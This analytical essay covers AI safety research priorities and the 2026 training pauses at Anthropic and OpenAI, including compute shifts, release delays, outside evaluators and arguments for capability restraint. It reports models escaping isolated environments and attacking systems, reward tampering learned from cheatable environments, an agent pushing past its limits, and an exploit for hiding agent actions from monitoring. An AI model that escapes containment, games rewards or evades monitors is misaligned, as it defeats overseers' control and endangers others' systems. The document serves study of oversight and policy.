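To help funders choose between topics, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 topics and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Only 53 took part. They gave each topic two scores from 1 to 5, one for how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and one for how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score out of 25.

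The first five topics below ranked highest. The last two scored well on importance but not on what $10 million could achieve:

| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
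| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing cyber capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| Protecting model weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

Most of the top topics involve measuring or monitoring models, which seems fairly safe to fund. A test of hacking ability doesn't make a model better at hacking unless a developer trains the model on it. Separation by access depends on the work in the bottom two rows. The experts thought this work was important but doubted that a small grant would advance it much.

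The exact order means little because only three people rated the importance of the top topic. If one of them had rated it 4 instead of 5, it would have fallen to third place. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

Neither rating measures what else the research would make possible, which is a bigger problem for differential development. One respondent feared that advances in dual-use capabilities could offset the safety benefits of the top-ranked topic, forecasting new abilities. Developers could also use forecasts of which abilities will appear as models grow to decide which models are worth building. Respondents also worried that tools for monitoring agents overlap with tools for watching people, and they wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control.

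These comments don't show how common such worries are. A future survey could ask every expert how much solving a topic would help developers build more capable models, and how much it would help attackers use them. Funders could then check the answers against measured side effects, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. For this to work, the measurements would need to cover consistency as well as average accuracy.

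A funder who is unsure about side effects can pay for the work and decide later what to publish. This is easiest when some results can be published without the others. For example, researchers could publish how well models did on a hacking test and keep the tasks private. It is much harder for a method that helps agents recover from mistakes, because the result is the method itself. Reviewers can check whether it made one model better at network attacks, but not how other developers will use it.

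### What the companies paused

Developers have more direct control, because they decide what a model trains on and when. Anthropic and OpenAI suspended some training in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into real computer systems. Most of the suspended work was reinforcement learning, which uses "environments" (practice tasks and the computer systems where a model attempts them).

| Pause | What stopped | What could continue | How long |
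|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models, and some cyber tests | Lower-risk environments | Several weeks, with some environments still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Other research and work on products | Two weeks, but the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

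Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had relied too heavily on one layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment. During the pause, it built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a better version of the classifier.

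OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used the time to isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run restarted on 28 August, though some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

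The September pause has ended too. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had paused after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and it resumed the training without any internet access (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). An 11-day pause would have begun on 20 September, so NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* probably misdates the incident in placing it on 2 September.

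Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between machines and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws they had used. An intruder would want the same skills, but OpenAI used them to make its own training safer, so a rule that held back all training in network attacks could also have weakened its defences.

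### Dangerous settings and dangerous skills

The pauses depended on how risky the training setting was. A run was more likely to stop if it involved a very capable model, tools, or a possible route to the internet. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Company engineers can check this kind of rule fairly easily because they don't have to decide what the model is learning.

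But the rule also ignores what the model is learning. Suppose one environment has the agent practise refunds on a live website, while another has it practise long programming tasks in a sealed computer. The refund practice is riskier during training, but the programming practice may make the model more useful to an intruder afterwards, because it improves planning and recovery from mistakes. A pause based on the setting would stop only the refund practice.

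OpenAI did distinguish some work by purpose, moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first so that this work could resume sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that most of the computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to runs testing safety and security improvements. A company can therefore stop most training of a model and still use the model to study safety.

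A common objection to slowing AI down is that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their work, so slowing the most advanced models would slow safety research too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this objection, although it argues against a race. OpenAI's experience partly answers the objection, because it suggests that researchers can keep working with existing models during a short pause. This answer is weaker for a pause of several years, since the most important problems might appear only in models that nobody had built.

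Anthropic also tried a more precise kind of selection. In April 2026, before the incidents, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for broken tasks, configuration errors or reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs. The company had been adding environments faster than it could vet them.

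To see what such flaws do, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-sized model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its isolated environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

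Here a developer chose training based on how it affected constraint reliability, because the flawed environments had rewarded the model for finishing a task by any means. The experiment is evidence that removing such environments makes a model safer, though another language model simulated the systems under attack. Anthropic also doesn't claim that cheating is the only cause of such behaviour.

But repairing an environment may also improve task reliability. A model that can't cheat on a programming exercise has to learn to write the program. Anthropic's account doesn't cover how the repaired environments affected general capability or cyber skills, so we can't tell how selective this method was. Anthropic's human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training.

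### Where the computing power went

Even a well-chosen pause may do little if the company moves its computing power to other projects. OpenAI has published a rare measurement of this. On 7 August, it placed extra security restrictions on Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

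These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI considers the pattern consistent with researchers moving to other models, and some researchers said they had done this.

The restrictions may still have been useful despite the shift. Computing power spent on a weaker model may do less to advance the most dangerous skills, and the restrictions did move Astra work to more secure systems. But when a company stops one training run, its research may not slow by the same amount.

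OpenAI also ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, even though its largest training run was on hold for most of the month. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Its computing power had also grown, so the pause may still have slowed its progress somewhat.

OpenAI suggests that discussions of pacing should cover how to use computing power that new controls have made unavailable for its original purpose. A plan for a selective pause could assign this capacity to safety work, for example to testing refusals or to monitoring, which OpenAI estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Without such a plan, the company is likely to use the capacity for whatever it wants to build next.

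### Holding back a release

A company can select for constraint reliability more directly when deciding whether to release a model than during training, because it can test the finished product. OpenAI delayed Astra while it strengthened the model's protections. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also much better than Sol at writing exploits.

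People deciding whether to release a model can distinguish the two kinds of reliability. A tester can measure how reliably Astra attacks a network without its safeguards, then how reliably it refuses with them in place. OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra based on a similar judgement about whether the model kept to its limits.

A company that holds back a model can still use it internally. This matters most to people who fear that AI will speed up AI research, because that research happens inside the company. OpenAI describes a long-running model that found a better way to train a small language model on a public benchmark. OpenAI says that in the same evaluation, the model's persistence led it past its limits, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. Delaying public release would not have prevented the training improvement or the breach of limits.

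Outsiders also have trouble checking what goes on inside AI companies. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers had access to code, documents and some staff, but had to use OpenAI's devices on its premises. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes when they published their summary in October.

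The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The arrangement was useful because it exposed weaknesses, but it would be a poor way to prove to a competitor that a pause was genuine. AI companies also worry that evaluators could pass their secrets to rivals.

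### Pacing more than one company

Anthropic distinguishes between a company's own decisions to put safety before speed and a process that protects the whole field from a race to cut corners. Some of its leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which calls for more coordination across the field. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful, effective, and verifiable mechanism for this as soon as possible.

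In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. That step would let outsiders know more, but it wouldn't require anyone to slow down.

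The US government has shown more interest in evaluating AI than in slowing its development. According to The Straits Times, the Trump administration, like AI companies and experts, has promoted outside evaluation as a way to advance AI safely without slowing it. The Associated Press reported in late September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord he signed that month with six technology companies covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary.

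OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its AI safety law, SB 53, by requiring companies to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The requirement would also bind competitors, but it would again regulate the setting in which models learn rather than the skills they acquire.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing can mean companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Such a pause ends when the company has evidence that it meets the standards. How well the pause separates safety from capability depends on the standard. A company could meet a standard that requires fewer failed tasks just by making its model more capable, but a standard that requires the model to stay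 within authorised limits would be harder to meet that way.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, argues for slowing AI development when safety requires it, which he calls capability restraint. Safety research takes time, even if AIs do most of it, so people need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. He wants governments and companies to build the ability to slow down before they know for certain they will need it.

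Carlsmith doubts that competition makes restraint irrational. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose the first country values extinction at 0 and a future it leads at 1. If its rival rushes, winning the race is worth 0.5 and losing it is worth at most 0.4, so the country should rush too. If its rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a future in which neither country dominates. Holding back is better if the country values that shared future at more than about 0.56. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so certainty that the other will race can cause a race. The argument fails if one government doesn't believe in the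 danger.

Carlsmith also accepts that delay does harm. He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year of causes that advanced AI might prevent, and that humanity runs other risks of about 0.1% a year while it waits. Roughly, a pause is worth continuing while each year reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than the harm from waiting that year. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the yearly reductions are 5 percentage points, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 and so on. A pause would then be worth continuing for about three years if the yearly harm is 0.75%, and about six if it is 0.1%.

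This is a strong reason to keep safety research going during a pause. If the pause also stopped the work that reduces the risk, the yearly gain could fall below what is lost by waiting almost immediately. For the same reason, Carlsmith thinks a plan for restraint should include a way to approve further development once it is safe enough. He prefers checks at each new level of capability to one long pause after which the race resumes.

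Restraint can also apply to only some kinds of AI system. Carlsmith discusses a proposal to give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build narrower tools instead. A program that can process refunds but not attack networks would be a simple example. He expects that relying on such tools would mean losing more of AI's benefits than advocates hope, but he thinks it important that restraint can steer development as well as stop it.

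### What an agreement could verify

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development for governments to check, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. An agreement could limit how much computing power anyone uses in training, and inspectors could look for violations. But the limit would apply equally to training that improves a model's refusals and training that improves its ability to carry out attacks.

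Limits on computing power also weaken as methods improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate continued during a pause, a secret project with a share c of the leading developer's computing power could catch up in

t = 8 × log₂(1/c) months

A project with a tenth as much computing power would take about 27 months, and one with a hundredth as much about 53 months. The estimate's 95% range is a halving every 5 to 14 months, so the 27 months could be anywhere from 17 to 47. A pause might slow the improvement of methods, because researchers need computing power to test ideas, but AI that does research could speed it up.

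Governments could find every secret research project only with a level of surveillance that Carlsmith considers frightening in itself. He is more optimistic about limits on computing power that tighten over time, and thinks a large coalition could make these work for at least a few years. He is much less confident about pauses lasting decades.

Approving safe projects is also difficult because a company would have to reveal how a new training run works to show that it improves safety. A national regulator could examine the plans in confidence, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. In an international body, the United States and China would each worry that inspectors might pass its methods to the other. The more precisely an agreement tries to separate safe reliability work from dangerous work, the more secrets each country has to share. A general limit on computing power is cruder but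 requires less disclosure.

Carlsmith worries most that an agreement could concentrate power, especially if one country enforced it through military dominance or if all advanced AI development moved into a single project. He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. Neither worry leads him to reject restraint, but he thinks its advocates should admit that some versions could do more harm than good.

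### How much time a lead provides

If only the leading companies slow down, attackers may get the same capabilities from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that these models are about 4 months behind the leading ones. AISI puts the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months.

Holding back a dangerous model keeps its capability from attackers at most until the company releases it or an equally capable open model appears, whichever comes first. If the open model is 4 months away, a 2-month delay gives at most 2 months of protection, and a 12-month delay gives at most 4. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or about a fifth of a 4-month lead, so the risk of open models catching up was a weak argument against them. It is a much stronger argument against a year-long pause that open-weight developers don't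 join.

The lag might not stay constant, though. Open-weight developers can learn from the leading companies' publications and model outputs, so a pause by those companies could slow them too. They could also catch up sooner if the leading companies' researchers left to join them. The average lag also doesn't show when an open model will be as reliable as a leading model at a particular attack, which may take longer than matching a benchmark score.

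Substitution weakens attempts to keep a skill from attackers more than it weakens attempts to prevent accidents. If OpenAI trains an agent in a better isolated system, that agent is less likely to break into another company's network, even if a rival trains a different agent carelessly. Defenders who get the leading model first can also use it to repair their systems in the few months before an open model catches up.

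Narayanan would accept a pause if there were strong evidence for it and if it would really affect attackers' access. In a discussion with Cotra, he added that open models would have to be unable to compete with the leading ones, since otherwise a pause wouldn't matter. The evidence they imagined was a trial in which AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox.

Because the lag is 4 to 7 months, a pause would affect attackers' access only temporarily. The real trial with laboratory novices falls far short of the imagined one. The cyber evidence is stronger, but it comes mostly from undefended networks.

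Restricting open models could make the lag longer, but in April 2025 Narayanan wasn't convinced that future risks justified it. He wanted evidence that attackers are held back by a lack of the advice a model can give, and a comparison with the cost of other defences. He also warned that governments could lose legitimacy by restricting people's freedom over speculative risks. Even a fairly weak Californian bill, SB 1047, had provoked a strong reaction.

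For cybersecurity, Narayanan suggested a measurement that would help decide what to slow. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in 2016, in which automated systems attacked and defended computers against one another. Narayanan wants tests like this to run continuously. Researchers could give both sides the same agent, make it more reliable, and see whether attackers or defenders gain more.
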